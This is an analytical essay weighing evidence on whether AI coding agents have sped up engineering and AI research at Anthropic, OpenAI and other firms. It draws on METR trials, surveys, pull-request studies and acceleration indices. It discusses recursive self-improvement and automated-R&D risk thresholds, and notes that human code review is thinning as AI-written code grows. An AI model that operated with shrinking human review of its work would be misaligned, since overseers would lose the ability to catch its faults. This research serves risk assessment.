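Anthropic reported that Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code merged into the company's main codebase in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. The figure counts lines that reached production and that Anthropic could attribute to Claude. Anthropic's leaders had publicly estimated 90 percent or more, but they also counted scripts and experimental code, which researchers often use briefly and discard.

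The lower figure may be conservative. Anthropic's system for attributing code misses some of Claude's lines, and the lines it doesn't credit to Claude include code that other software generated automatically. But leaving out experimental code is a drawback when measuring AI research, because much of a researcher's coding is for experiments that never reach production.

The share of lines written by agents is also a poor measure of how much work people have stopped doing. Anthropic's typical engineer merged about eight times as many lines a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. If Claude wrote 80 percent of those lines, the other 20 percent would still be 1.6 times the engineer's daily output in 2024. The share can rise steeply because agents add new code, even if people write as much as before. The share also counts a line that took a week of thought the same as a line of routine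 setup.

### Success rates at Anthropic

Anthropic also measures how often Claude Code completes what its staff ask for. On the most open-ended tasks, where the engineer isn't sure what the answer looks like, the success rate rose from about 26 percent to 76 percent in the six months to May 2026. In one such session, a routine upgrade had started to crash tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude access to the computing cluster but little information about the problem. Claude tested one setting at a time, found the debugging option that caused the crashes, reproduced the fault and confirmed a fix. This took about two hours, and Anthropic thinks it would normally have taken two to three days.

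A session counts as a success if another copy of Claude judges that the agent clearly did what the user wanted without needing corrections. The judge may share the agent's blind spots, and a fault that appears a week later wouldn't affect the result. Staff also choose which problems to give Claude, so the success rate can change when their choices do. A rise of 50 percentage points is too large to dismiss for these reasons, but a 76 percent success rate doesn't mean Claude could do 76 percent of Anthropic's open-ended engineering.

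Success rates are much lower under a stricter measure. Anthropic studied 400,000 sessions by users in many occupations, and its stricter measure required hard evidence of success, such as passing tests or saved code changes that matched the request. By that standard, 15 percent of sessions succeeded when the user was new to the subject, and 28 to 33 percent did when the user had at least intermediate knowledge. When partial successes counted and hard evidence wasn't required, the rates rose to 77 percent for novices and just over 90 percent for the others. Some sessions without hard evidence surely went well, so the true rate lies between these measures. The gap between novices and more knowledgeable users also suggests that an agent's success depends partly on the person directing it.

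### The training-code test

Anthropic's clearest comparison between Claude and a person is a fixed exercise in which Claude receives code that trains a small AI model and has to make it run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. Claude rewrites the code, runs it, times it and repeats. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster on average. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster. Anthropic says a skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster.

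Anthropic warns against reading the figure of 52 as a speed-up of real model training. The gain depends heavily on how inefficient the starting code is, and companies have already removed much of the waste from their real training code. Comparing the models with each other and with a person on the same exercise is more informative. On that exercise, Claude went from slightly below a skilled researcher's result to far above it in less than a year.

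The human figure reflects a day's work at most, so it doesn't show what a person could reach in a week. The exercise also suits agents very well, because it has a single number to improve and a quick way to check every attempt. It is strong evidence that agents can optimise code towards a goal that someone else has set, but much weaker evidence about OpenAI's low success rates in building software, where the goal is often harder to define.

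### Whether working code is good enough to keep

Code can pass every test and still be hard for another engineer to understand or extend. In a follow-up to its original time-horizon paper, METR found that agents perform substantially worse when their work is scored as a whole instead of by automatic checks. METR's headline time horizons use automatic checks, so they overstate how much of the agents' work a company could merge unchanged.

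Anthropic reports that many of its staff considered Claude's code worse than human code in late 2025 and about equal by mid-2026, though not everyone agreed. These are overall impressions from people who use and build the product, and Anthropic gave no results from blind reviews of the code.

Agents have also become useful reviewers. Anthropic now has an automated reviewer check each proposed code change before anyone merges it. When the company tested the tool on past work, it estimated that the tool would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on claude.ai, all of which skilled engineers had missed. According to iXBT, researchers at OpenAI still thought in November that AI was worse than they were at judging code quality.

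### How close agents are to a superhuman coder

AI 2027's definition of a superhuman coder requires a company to be able to run 30 agents per researcher, and the number in use is rising fast. In mid-August, OpenAI (2026) counted 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday in its research organisation, where an agent-workday is eight hours of running time. By October the figure was 5.7 per researcher, or about two agents running around the clock. More than two-thirds of researchers ran at least four agents at once, and more than a tenth ran at least 16. These figures measure how many agents people chose to use, and the company could perhaps run more.

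It is harder to judge whether that many agents would fit within the required 5 percent of a company's computing power. At OpenAI's customer prices, the median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day in October, and a researcher at the 90th percentile used $23,000 worth. OpenAI's own costs are probably lower, and spending alone doesn't show what share of its computing power the agents use. Prices are also falling. OpenAI says GPT-6.2 Sol scores within half a percentage point of GPT-6.2 Astra on the coding benchmark FrontierCode 2.0, at about a fifth of the cost per task.

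Agents appear to fall short of the required 30-fold speed on most work. METR's "several times faster" applies only to tasks that agents complete, and it compares them with skilled contractors, who are slower than a company's best coder on familiar code. Claude repaired the crashing training jobs in two hours, which was 8 to 12 times faster than normal, assuming eight-hour workdays.

Much larger multiples usually involve many small jobs. In April 2026 Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand, and the engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years. That comes to about ten working hours per fix. METR wouldn't treat such a project as a single four-year task, because agents can work on the pieces separately.

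Agents are furthest from matching the best human engineer across the whole job. They beat a skilled researcher at speeding up a small training program, but at OpenAI they completed only a quarter of tasks that involved writing code to run finished models. METR examined Anthropic's internal data from August to October 2026, and the company's staff told it that research there advanced mainly with AI assistance rather than through fully autonomous contributions (Infobae, *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA*, 2026). METR saw signs that autonomous work would soon play a larger part.

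## Whether more code made people more productive

By the spring of 2026 programmers were probably getting more useful work done with coding agents, but the gain was much smaller than the growth in the amount of code they produced. Engineers at Anthropic merged eight times as many lines of code a day as in 2024. When METR asked technical workers how much more valuable AI had made their work, the median answers ranged from 1.4 to 2 times. The second premise depends on the gain in useful work, because more code alone doesn't speed up research.

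### METR's trial of early 2025

The best-known experiment on this question found that AI slowed programmers down. In early 2025 METR asked 16 experienced open-source developers to list the tasks they planned to do, then decided at random whether they could use AI on each one. Random assignment spreads easy and hard tasks evenly between the two groups, so the difference in average completion time measures the effect of AI. According to Platformer, the developers mainly used Cursor Pro, a code editor with built-in AI, and Claude 3.5, a model from 2024.

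Tasks took 19 percent longer with AI (confidence interval 2 to 39 percent), according to METR's later summary (2026). The developers overestimated AI's benefit by about 40 percentage points, so they must have thought it saved them roughly a fifth of their time. Fortune reported that the slowdown also surprised Joel Becker and Nate Rush, two of the researchers who ran the trial.

The slowdown is now mostly of historical interest, because the sample was small and the tools are long out of date. The gap between what people believed and what was measured is still relevant, because much of the later evidence is people's own estimates.

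### Developers who wouldn't work without AI

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools. It included ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, who worked on more than 800 tasks. With AI, the returning developers took 18 percent less time per task and the new ones took 4 percent less. The confidence intervals run from 38 percent less time to 9 percent more for the returning developers, and from 15 percent less to 9 percent more for the new ones, so both include the possibility of no effect.

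METR considers these results unreliable, mainly because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and between 30 and 50 percent of participants said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One developer avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would otherwise take 20.

A trial can miss a real gain if developers withhold tasks that AI would speed up. Suppose AI halves the time for three of a developer's ten equally long tasks and makes no difference to the other seven. It then saves 15 percent of the developer's time, but the trial will find no saving if the developer withholds those three tasks.

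METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made people less willing to do tasks by hand. Some participants worked on something else while an agent ran, so they couldn't easily say how long a task had taken. Others abandoned tasks they had to do without AI, and one participant completed none of those tasks. METR thinks the true speed-up was probably larger than its estimates, but that the data are very weak evidence of how much larger.

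The refusals to work without AI are weak evidence that it helps, but people may also prefer AI because it makes work less tiring. One participant compared working without it to walking across a city after getting used to taking an Uber.

### Faster work and more valuable work

Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers, academics and managers. To measure speed, it asked how much longer their tasks would have taken without AI. To measure value, it asked, among other things, how many months they would have needed without AI to deliver work as valuable as what they delivered last month.

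The median answer was 3 times for speed and 1.4 to 2 times for the three questions about value. METR had expected a gap because people use AI for tasks they would otherwise have skipped. In one of its examples, a researcher spends 4 hours of a 40-hour week using AI to build a website that would have taken 120 hours by hand. Without AI, the week's work would have taken 36 + 120 = 156 hours, so the speed-up is 3.9 times. If the website hardly matters to the research, the gain in value is close to zero.

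Even the estimates of value may be too high. Seven respondents answered "ten times" or more to at least two of the value questions. METR could look at the public work of two of them and was confident that both had overstated the gain. METR's own staff gave lower estimates than any other group, perhaps because they knew how wrong the developers in the first trial had been. The sample also wasn't representative, because only about 2 percent of the people METR emailed responded and many other participants came from its staff's professional networks.

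On one of the value questions, respondents estimated their gain at 1.3 times for March 2025 and 2 times for March 2026, and expected 2.5 times a year later. The direction is plausible, but respondents gave the 2025 figure from memory, for a period when METR's trial measured a slowdown.

Estimates of speed from records of actual work vary even more. METR (2026) analyzed Claude Code transcripts from seven of its technical staff and estimated that AI had made the tasks they used it for 1.5 to 13 times faster. METR's analyst thought the true gain in productivity was substantially lower and treated these figures as a soft upper limit.

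### Why Anthropic doubts its own figures

Anthropic calls its eightfold rise in merged lines "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", because line counts measure quantity and not quality. Anthropic says it doesn't reward staff for writing more lines, so they have no direct reason to inflate the count. But agents can still inflate it by using more lines than a person would for the same job.

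In March 2026 Anthropic polled 130 members of its research teams. The median respondent estimated that Claude Mythos Preview let them produce about four times as much as they could without any AI model, on the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway. Anthropic expects the true gain to be somewhat lower, because many respondents may not have thought carefully about how the gain was defined or about their own biases. It also cites METR's finding that developers can overestimate how much AI helps them. It still finds the overall result plausible and believes that many of its technical staff do their core work several times faster.

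METR suspects that people answering Anthropic's surveys imagine doing by hand everything they did with AI. The March poll partly guards against this because it covered only projects that staff would have pursued anyway. But a researcher can still add charts, dashboards and extra tests to such a project because they now take little effort. The figure of 4 is therefore probably closer to METR's speed measure, which had a median of 3, than to its measures of value. Part of the remaining difference may be real, since Anthropic's staff were using a model that the company hadn't yet released.

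*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) uses engineers' self-reported uplift to estimate how much a better model speeds up the development of the next one. If engineers overstate their uplift, that estimate will be too high.

### A company that set out to double its output

Records from ordinary companies avoid the problem of self-reports. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a target of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. A pull request is a proposed set of code changes that colleagues can review before it is merged.

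The company's average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, 2.09 times as many. By then, the company attributed about 90 percent of its pull requests to AI. So a company can hand nearly all of its coding to AI, by the kind of measure discussed in the previous section, while its output per developer only doubles.

AI may not have caused all of that increase. Early adopters were already far more productive than their coworkers, so he and his colleagues compared each developer with their own earlier record rather than with non-users. They then subtracted the change over the same months among coworkers whose use of AI hadn't changed. By this estimate, AI raised the number of pull requests by a factor of 1.46 at the level of use in April 2026. About 12 percent came as soon as a developer started using AI, and the rest grew as they used it more.

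This method controls for lasting differences between developers and for anything that affected the whole company in a given month. It can't rule out that some developers became more eager to meet the target at the same time as they adopted AI, which would make AI's effect look too large. It could also underestimate the effect, because if a better model helped everyone at once, the method would treat part of that gain as a company-wide trend. Two stricter methods gave average gains of only 14 and 18 percent, neither statistically significant at the usual 5 percent level, so the size of the effect is much less certain than its direction.

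The median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines, which suggests that developers didn't meet the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. Extra working days explained at most a fifth of the gain. Developers also added more features and fixed more bugs. Bug fixes grew the most, to 2.6 times their earlier level, but the researchers couldn't tell how many repaired old faults and how many repaired faults that AI had introduced.

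The share of pull requests that developers merged fell from 91 to 85 percent, while the share that undid earlier changes stayed roughly flat. These figures are evidence against a sudden collapse in quality. But code that works today and becomes hard to maintain later would not show up in either measure.

The gains also depended on the age of the project. Starting to use AI raised output by 44 percent in projects created since 2022 and by 12 percent in older ones, where the effect was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. METR's first trial, which found a slowdown, also involved mature projects. AI companies write a lot of new code for experiments, so their gains may be closer to 44 percent.

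He et al. regard their results as an upper bound for the industry, because the company paid for unlimited AI use and pushed hard for it. AI laboratories may exceed that bound. In all of April 2026, the company spent an average of $856 per developer on Claude Code, a little over a third of what the median OpenAI researcher used in a single day that October.

### From written code to released software

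*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) measured output at successive stages for more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the largest site for sharing code. Developers write lines of code, save related changes together as a "commit", propose them in a pull request, and eventually package a project as a release that others can install.

Demirer and colleagues compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from exactly one year earlier, because a comparison group from the same year might have included people who were using AI privately. They also required the earlier developer to have been active on the matching date, since people often try new tools when they are about to work more.

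To check whether busy people adopting new tools could explain the increase, the researchers applied the same method to two tools without AI. GitHub Pro, a paid subscription, had no lasting effect. Docker, a tool for packaging software, came with a lasting rise of about 23 percent in commits. Docker may make people more productive, but even if busy adopters accounted for that whole rise, they would explain only a small part of the increase with AI.

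The table gives the change in output 21 to 30 weeks after adoption. Interactive agents work alongside a developer, while autonomous agents complete a task alone.

| Output | Autocomplete | Interactive agents | All tools, including autonomous agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | 3.3 times | 8.4 times | 17.3 times |
| Commits | 1.4 times | 2.1 times | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 1.1 times | 1.7 times | 2.5 times |
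| Projects worked on | 1.1 times | 1.3 times | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.1 times | 1.2 times | 1.3 times |

In the column for interactive agents, developers changed 8.4 times as many lines of code, close to the eightfold rise at Anthropic, but made only 1.2 times as many releases.

The headline results, a rise of up to 180 percent in coding activity and 30 percent in releases, come from the last column. Demirer and colleagues calculated them by adding separate estimates for the three kinds of tool, which for commits were 36, 109 and 34 percent. The autocomplete estimate comes from people who adopted it in 2022 and the other two from people who adopted agents in 2025, so no single group of developers showed the whole gain. Autonomous agents can't publish releases themselves, so they add nothing to the releases figure.

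These figures average each developer's percentage change, which gives occasional programmers as much weight as prolific ones. Going from one commit a week to two counts as a 100 percent gain. Interactive agents raised commits by 217 percent among the least active quarter of developers but by only 62 percent among the most active. Engineers at AI companies are probably more like the most active developers.

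Software releases are also an imperfect measure of finished research. A laboratory can benefit from a script that only one person uses once, and Demirer and colleagues had no data on software for internal use. For consumer software, they found that more new apps appeared in the largest app stores after mid-2025, but total use of new apps didn't rise. The extra apps may have been poor, or users may have needed more time to find them.

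### How much extra code can help

Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinking gains with a model in which each stage combines the output of the previous stage with human effort, such as reviewing changes and deciding what to release. Their data fit an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, meaning that extra code is a poor replacement for that effort. If human effort stays fixed and earlier output rises by a factor A, the next stage's output rises by

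[θ × A^(−3) + (1 − θ)]^(−1/3)

where θ, a number between 0 and 1, measures how heavily the next stage depends on the earlier output. If θ is 0.5, eight times as much code raises the next stage's output by a factor of 1.26, and unlimited code would raise it by no more than that to two decimal places. If θ is 0.9, eight times as much code gives 2.14 and unlimited code gives 2.15. In both cases, the first eightfold increase delivers almost all the benefit that extra code can bring.

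The model is too strict because developers who write less code can spend more time on the later stages. Demirer and colleagues chose its elasticity to fit the decline they had observed, so it isn't independent evidence for a human bottleneck. If agents write wordier code, the number of lines would rise much faster than the number of releases even without a bottleneck.

The studies also differ on why the gains grow over time. At the company that He and colleagues studied, output rose as developers used AI more, but each new model arrived while use was already climbing steeply, so they could not separate the effect of better models from the effect of heavier use. Demirer and colleagues followed a fixed group of early Claude Code users, saw their gains jump after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5, and concluded that better models mattered more than practice. If they are right, the figures from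 2025 and early 2026 understate what later models can do, whereas gains from practice would level off as people became skilled.

### Code review as the new bottleneck

Anthropic says human review became a bottleneck once its engineers began to produce more code, and describes this as an example of Amdahl's law. Its staff also come up with more ideas, tools and simulations than the company can pursue.

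A study by He and colleagues found that reviewers at their company couldn't keep up. Developers there opened 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025, but only 1.5 times as many people reviewed them.

| Share of pull requests | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| Human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| Automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

Pull requests that the company attributed to AI also took about 20 percent longer to go from first human review to merging than other changes of similar size by the same authors. Human review therefore slowed some work down, while the company merged other work without it.

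Reviewers seem to be paying less attention elsewhere too. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examines between 54,000 and 162,000 merged pull requests per quarter. Human reviewers left fewer comments per thousand lines over time, including on code with no sign of AI use. Pull requests involving AI were typically about 8 percentage points less likely to get a human review, but this gap disappeared when each contributor counted equally, which suggests that a few prolific contributors were responsible for it. *On Autopilot?* (2026) reports that in open-source projects, 79 percent of the merged pull requests that people wrote with AI received no review or comment from anyone else.

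A company that skips human review can keep its speed, at least for a while, but whether it gets more useful work done depends on how many faults get through. Faults are a particular concern in research, because an experiment with a subtle bug may run normally and give a wrong answer that researchers then build on.

Supporters of the rapid-takeoff argument can take encouragement from how quickly the company adapted. Automated review overtook human review within months of the June 2025 target, and developers didn't undo changes at a higher rate. If AI reviewers become reliable enough, people will no longer need to read most code, and the review bottleneck will largely disappear. The existing evidence doesn't establish that they are reliable enough, because the company's measures would miss faults that nobody noticed soon after merging.

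### From eight times the lines to twice the work

The table gives an invented example of how lines of code can rise eightfold while finished work rises much less. The last two rows are calculated from the others, which are all assumptions. The assumed doubling in lines per project is slightly more than the growth in pull requests that He and colleagues measured. The other assumptions are only illustrative.

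| An engineer's week | 2024, without agents | 2026, with agents |
|---|---|---|
| Main projects finished | 4 | 8 |
| Lines per main project | 100 | 200 |
| Hours writing code per main project | 6 | 0 |
| Hours planning, testing and reviewing per main project | 4 | 4 |
| Extra jobs that nobody would have done by hand | 0 | 8 |
| Lines per extra job | – | 200 |
| Hours directing and checking each extra job | – | 1 |
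| Total lines | 400 | 3,200 |
| Total hours | 40 | 40 |

The engineer now merges eight times as many lines but finishes only twice as many main projects. If an extra job is worth a tenth of a main project, the week's work is now worth 8 + 0.8 = 8.8 main projects instead of 4, or 2.2 times as much.

The engineer's honest estimate of how much faster AI made the work would be higher than the gain in value. Assume that each extra job would have taken six hours to write by hand, plus the hour of directing and checking. Doing the whole week's work without AI would then take 8 × 10 + 8 × 7 = 136 hours, which is 3.4 times as long. Without any exaggeration, the same week can therefore be described as producing 8 times as many lines, going 3.4 times as fast or producing 2.2 times as much value.

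The engineer could get more valuable work done by merging less code. Dropping the extra jobs would leave time for ten main projects, raising the gain in value to 2.5 times and cutting the gain in lines to 5 times. If the agents' code were harder to follow and each project needed two more hours of review, the engineer would finish 6.7 projects, only 1.7 times as many as in 2024. Agents already write all the code in this example, so even faster coding wouldn't help. The engineer could finish more projects only by spending less time planning, testing and reviewing each one.

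## Whether AI progress as a whole has sped up

By October 2026, Anthropic's models were probably improving about twice as fast as a year earlier, and METR attributed most of the acceleration to the company's own use of AI. The best publicly available models improved only slightly faster than before, and the difference was too small to distinguish from noise. The second premise requires faster AI progress as well as faster staff, so it matters which finding better reflects AI progress as a whole.

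### What Anthropic's automation index counts

In September 2026 Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced an index of how much of the company's AI research and development Claude performs. The index uses Epoch AI's scale, which runs from AL0 to AL5. The table lists the levels that Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes.

| Level | What the AI does | What people do |
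|---|---|---|
| AL0 | Nothing | Everything |
| AL3 ("collaborates") | Large portions of a task | Direct it closely |
| AL4 ("leads") | Most of a task, from a high-level prompt | Supervise |
| AL5 (fully autonomous) | Finds a problem, decides what work it needs, builds and tests a solution, and deploys it | Nothing |

Claude led 26 percent of the work in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. More than 90 percent of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5. The word "leads" somewhat overstates Claude's role at AL4, because a person still writes the prompt and supervises.

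Anthropic based the index on Slack messages and other internal records, and used its Claude models to rate the work. A constant bias in Claude's ratings couldn't explain much of a rise from 1 to 26 percent, but a bias that changed over time could. Tasks given to Claude leave a written trail and a researcher's own thinking doesn't, so as staff delegate more, the records may capture more of Claude's work and less of theirs. Anthropic plans to let outside evaluators monitor the index, which would help most if they rated a sample of the work themselves.

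Even an accurate index wouldn't measure speed. If the 26 percent of work that Claude leads took no time and nothing else changed, Amdahl's law would give a speed-up of 1 / 0.74, or 1.35. Claude also helps with most of the remaining work, which would raise this figure. The hours that people spend supervising would lower it. The formula requires shares of the work that people did before they had agents, but the index covers today's work, some of which nobody would have done by hand. According to The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, about 30,000 agents were working on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time in August.

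The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes an extrapolation by Benjamin Todd, who expects Claude to lead Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and thinks nearly full automation is plausible by the end of that year. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better versions of themselves.) Six months of data can't support such precise dates. A straight line through 1 percent in February and 26 percent in August reaches 100 percent in early 2028, while an S-shaped curve through the same two points reaches 90 percent in early 2027.

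### OpenAI's automated research intern

On 6 September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had built an automated research intern, a goal it had set in autumn 2025. OpenAI uses the term for a system that can do clearly specified research work under human direction, including some tasks that would take a skilled researcher several days.

This definition doesn't include a success rate. By October, agents at OpenAI completed 35 percent of the tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. Between January and July, a person had to intervene at least once in more than half of the successful tasks of that length. If that was still true in October, agents finished fewer than 18 percent of these tasks without help. An intervention may be only a short correction, so people didn't necessarily do much of the work.

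OpenAI also sorted its agents' output by type of research work. Output of every type grew between January and August, but high-level planning remained a tiny part of the total. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* similarly argues that the number of agents OpenAI runs reflects how much work researchers hand over, not how many researchers the agents could replace.

The number of experiments is closer to a measure of progress, because AI research advances by trying ideas out. In August the average number per active experimenter at OpenAI was the highest since the company began counting in January 2025. Agents may have contributed, but OpenAI's computing power had also grown considerably, and more chips allow more experiments even if nobody works faster. OpenAI also reported small signs that agents were removing delays. Researchers posted fewer requests for technical help on a main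 internal channel, and several teams saw attendance at their help sessions fall. One of those teams stopped holding sessions to work on other improvements.

OpenAI thinks that agents are "meaningfully accelerating research progress" but that overall progress probably won't keep pace with its measures of agent use. It didn't estimate the overall speed-up.

Ramez Naam was more sceptical, and in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026) he described agents' performance on OpenAI's real research tasks as flat. OpenAI judged that success rates had generally risen between January and July, and its October figures were higher still. Naam's case is stronger on reliability, because the length of task that agents complete 80 percent of the time had barely changed.

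Agents can also speed up research without being reliable. If a success saves a researcher five hours and a failure wastes half an hour, an agent that succeeds 35 percent of the time still saves about 1.4 hours per attempt on average. Low reliability is a good reason to doubt that agents could run research alone, but it is weaker evidence against a speedup.

### Anthropic's test for a doubled pace

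In its system cards, the safety reports it publishes with new models, Anthropic also assesses directly whether AI has caused a sustained twofold acceleration in progress. Claude Opus 5.5, released in September 2026, did not meet that standard. According to thezvi, the card's estimate was a speed-up of at least 1.5-fold.

The measurement starts with Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one score. Analysts compare how fast the scores of successive models rose before and after a chosen date:

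acceleration = points gained per year after the date / points gained per year before it

If scores had been rising by 10 points a year and then rose by 19 in one year, the acceleration would be 1.9. Someone must then judge whether the faster pace will last and how much of it AI caused. Larger training runs, better data or a good idea from a human researcher could also raise the acceleration.

Doubling the total pace is a demanding standard. If software accounts for half of AI progress, as AI 2027 assumes, and computing power keeps growing at its old rate, AI would have to make software improve three times as fast, because 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 = 2. Anthropic could therefore fall short of the standard even if AI had more than doubled the speed of its software research.

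Anthropic itself tests whether AI progress as a whole has sped up. In an earlier risk report, from February 2026, it argued that Claude Opus 4.6 posed little risk of automating research because the model couldn't easily do the jobs of entry-level researchers. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that this conclusion rested mainly on a survey of 16 staff. METR (2026) judged that the report didn't adequately support its conclusion, partly because AI could speed up research substantially before fully automating it. Measuring the overall pace of progress can detect a speedup of that kind.

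Anthropic published another risk report in August. METR compared the public and private versions with internal data and concluded that the public one "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. Companies have reasons both to overstate and to understate acceleration. Fast progress attracts investors, and Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, but crossing a risk threshold can bring costly safety obligations.

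### METR's measurements inside Anthropic

The most detailed outside evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Over 11 weeks, METR examined Anthropic's data on training, computing power, staff numbers and unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 people.

Scores on Anthropic's index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. From all its evidence, METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025. METR wouldn't have been surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3.

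This estimate relies partly on models that nobody outside Anthropic can use. The system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 gave an acceleration of 1.7, and Infobae reports that METR's figure was higher because it included these newer models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes three such models, whose training finished between July and October 2026.

Unreleased models give a more current picture, but the comparison is fair only if analysts date all models the same way. Suppose models normally come out two months after training ends, and analysts date older models from their release but the newest ones from the end of training. A year's progress would then appear to take ten months, so progress would look 1.2 times as fast even if its pace had not changed.

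METR was confident that Anthropic's acceleration didn't come from faster growth in training compute. According to Infobae, METR estimated, with great uncertainty, that AI caused about 80 percent of the current acceleration. METR thought other causes had probably played a large role in late 2025 and that AI's contribution had grown since.

Combining the two estimates gives a rough answer to Anthropic's own test. An acceleration of 1.9 times adds 0.9 to the original pace, and 80 percent of that is about 0.7, so AI alone would have made progress about 1.7 times as fast. The same calculation gives 1.4 at the low end of the confidence interval and 2.4 at the high end. The central estimate is slightly below a doubling, but a doubling is well within that range. thezvi reports that Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, thought Anthropic had already crossed its safety policy's threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

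If software provides half of progress, a total pace 1.7 times as fast means that software improved about 2.4 times as fast. That figure compares the present with a period when Anthropic's researchers already had some help from AI. Kokotajlo and Lifland define the progress multiplier relative to having no AI at all, so the figure would be higher by their definition.

METR also gave reasons why the true acceleration could be smaller. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the improvement in real work. Progress between 2023 and 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make a return to normal look like acceleration. If Anthropic's normal pace was 20 percent above the one METR used for comparison, the acceleration factor would fall from 1.9 to about 1.6. METR gave little weight to the informal polls in which Anthropic's staff reported a twelvefold uplift.

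Readers can't fully check METR's conclusions, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR said that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it. METR doesn't accept payment for such assessments, although AI companies give it free use of their models.

Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that explaining exactly what drives the speed-up would help competitors go faster too. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions and wrote that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, "but it's hard to say exactly how much". He promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis.

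### The public record

The Epoch Capabilities Index offers a check that doesn't depend on confidential data. In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Epoch AI estimated that the best score had risen by about 15 points a year since April 2024, about 90 percent faster than before. Using data up to September 2026, Epoch later estimated that the best score had risen by 14 points a year since September 2024.

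The jump in April 2024 came before Claude Code and Codex existed, at about the time companies began training models to reason at length before answering. Progress can therefore nearly double in speed without coding agents, so an acceleration that coincides with wider use of agents is only weak evidence that the agents caused it. This is why METR's attempt to separate the causes matters.

If AI was speeding up software research in 2026, the index should have risen faster than its earlier pace of 15 points a year. Suppose half of progress comes from software and AI makes software improve 1.5 times as fast, the multiplier AI 2027 gave its fictional company for early 2026. The total pace would then be 0.5 × 1.5 + 0.5 = 1.25 times the earlier one, or about 19 points a year. The best score rose from 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, or about 16 points a year.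 Taken at face value, that implies a software multiplier of 1.13.

The difference between 16 and 19 points a year amounts to about three points over 13 months, which is small compared with the uncertainty in the index. If each of the two scores could be off by two points, their difference could easily be off by nearly three. A comparison of a few well-known models shows that the choice of models also matters.

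| From | To | Points gained | Points per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | o1 (December 2024) | 16.5 | 9 |
| o1 (December 2024) | GPT-5 (August 2025) | 7.7 | 12 |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | 17 | 16 |

These figures suggest steady acceleration, with the latest period about a third faster than the one before. Epoch's estimates, which describe the trend in the best scores over longer periods, suggest hardly any acceleration since 2024. The two differ even though they use the same index, so the data can't reliably distinguish an acceleration of 1.25 from none.

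Slower growth in other sources of progress, such as computing power, training data and the number of researchers, could also hide a real speed-up in software. Researchers were already using AI in the period that the 15 points a year come from, so that figure doesn't measure progress without AI. The next table shows how two modest assumptions of this kind would change the prediction. In every row except the first, AI now makes software improve 1.5 times as fast as it would without AI.

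| Assumption | Predicted points per year |
|---|---|
| AI help hasn't changed | 15 |
| AI provided no help in the earlier period | 19 |
| AI already made software improve 1.2 times as fast in the earlier period | 17 |
| AI provided no help earlier, but the other half of progress is now 20 percent slower | 17 |
| AI already helped by a factor of 1.2, and the other half is now 20 percent slower | 16 |

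The last row matches the observed pace, so the public index can't rule out a multiplier of 1.5. The match isn't evidence for that multiplier, though, because the assumptions are invented and OpenAI says its own computing power has grown considerably.

A multiplier as large as the one METR's figures imply would be easier to detect. If growth in the best public score had sped up by a factor of 1.9, the score would have risen by about 28 points a year rather than 16. Part of the gap could come from comparing one company with the whole industry, since a company can improve faster than the leader while it catches up. The two indexes also combine benchmarks differently.

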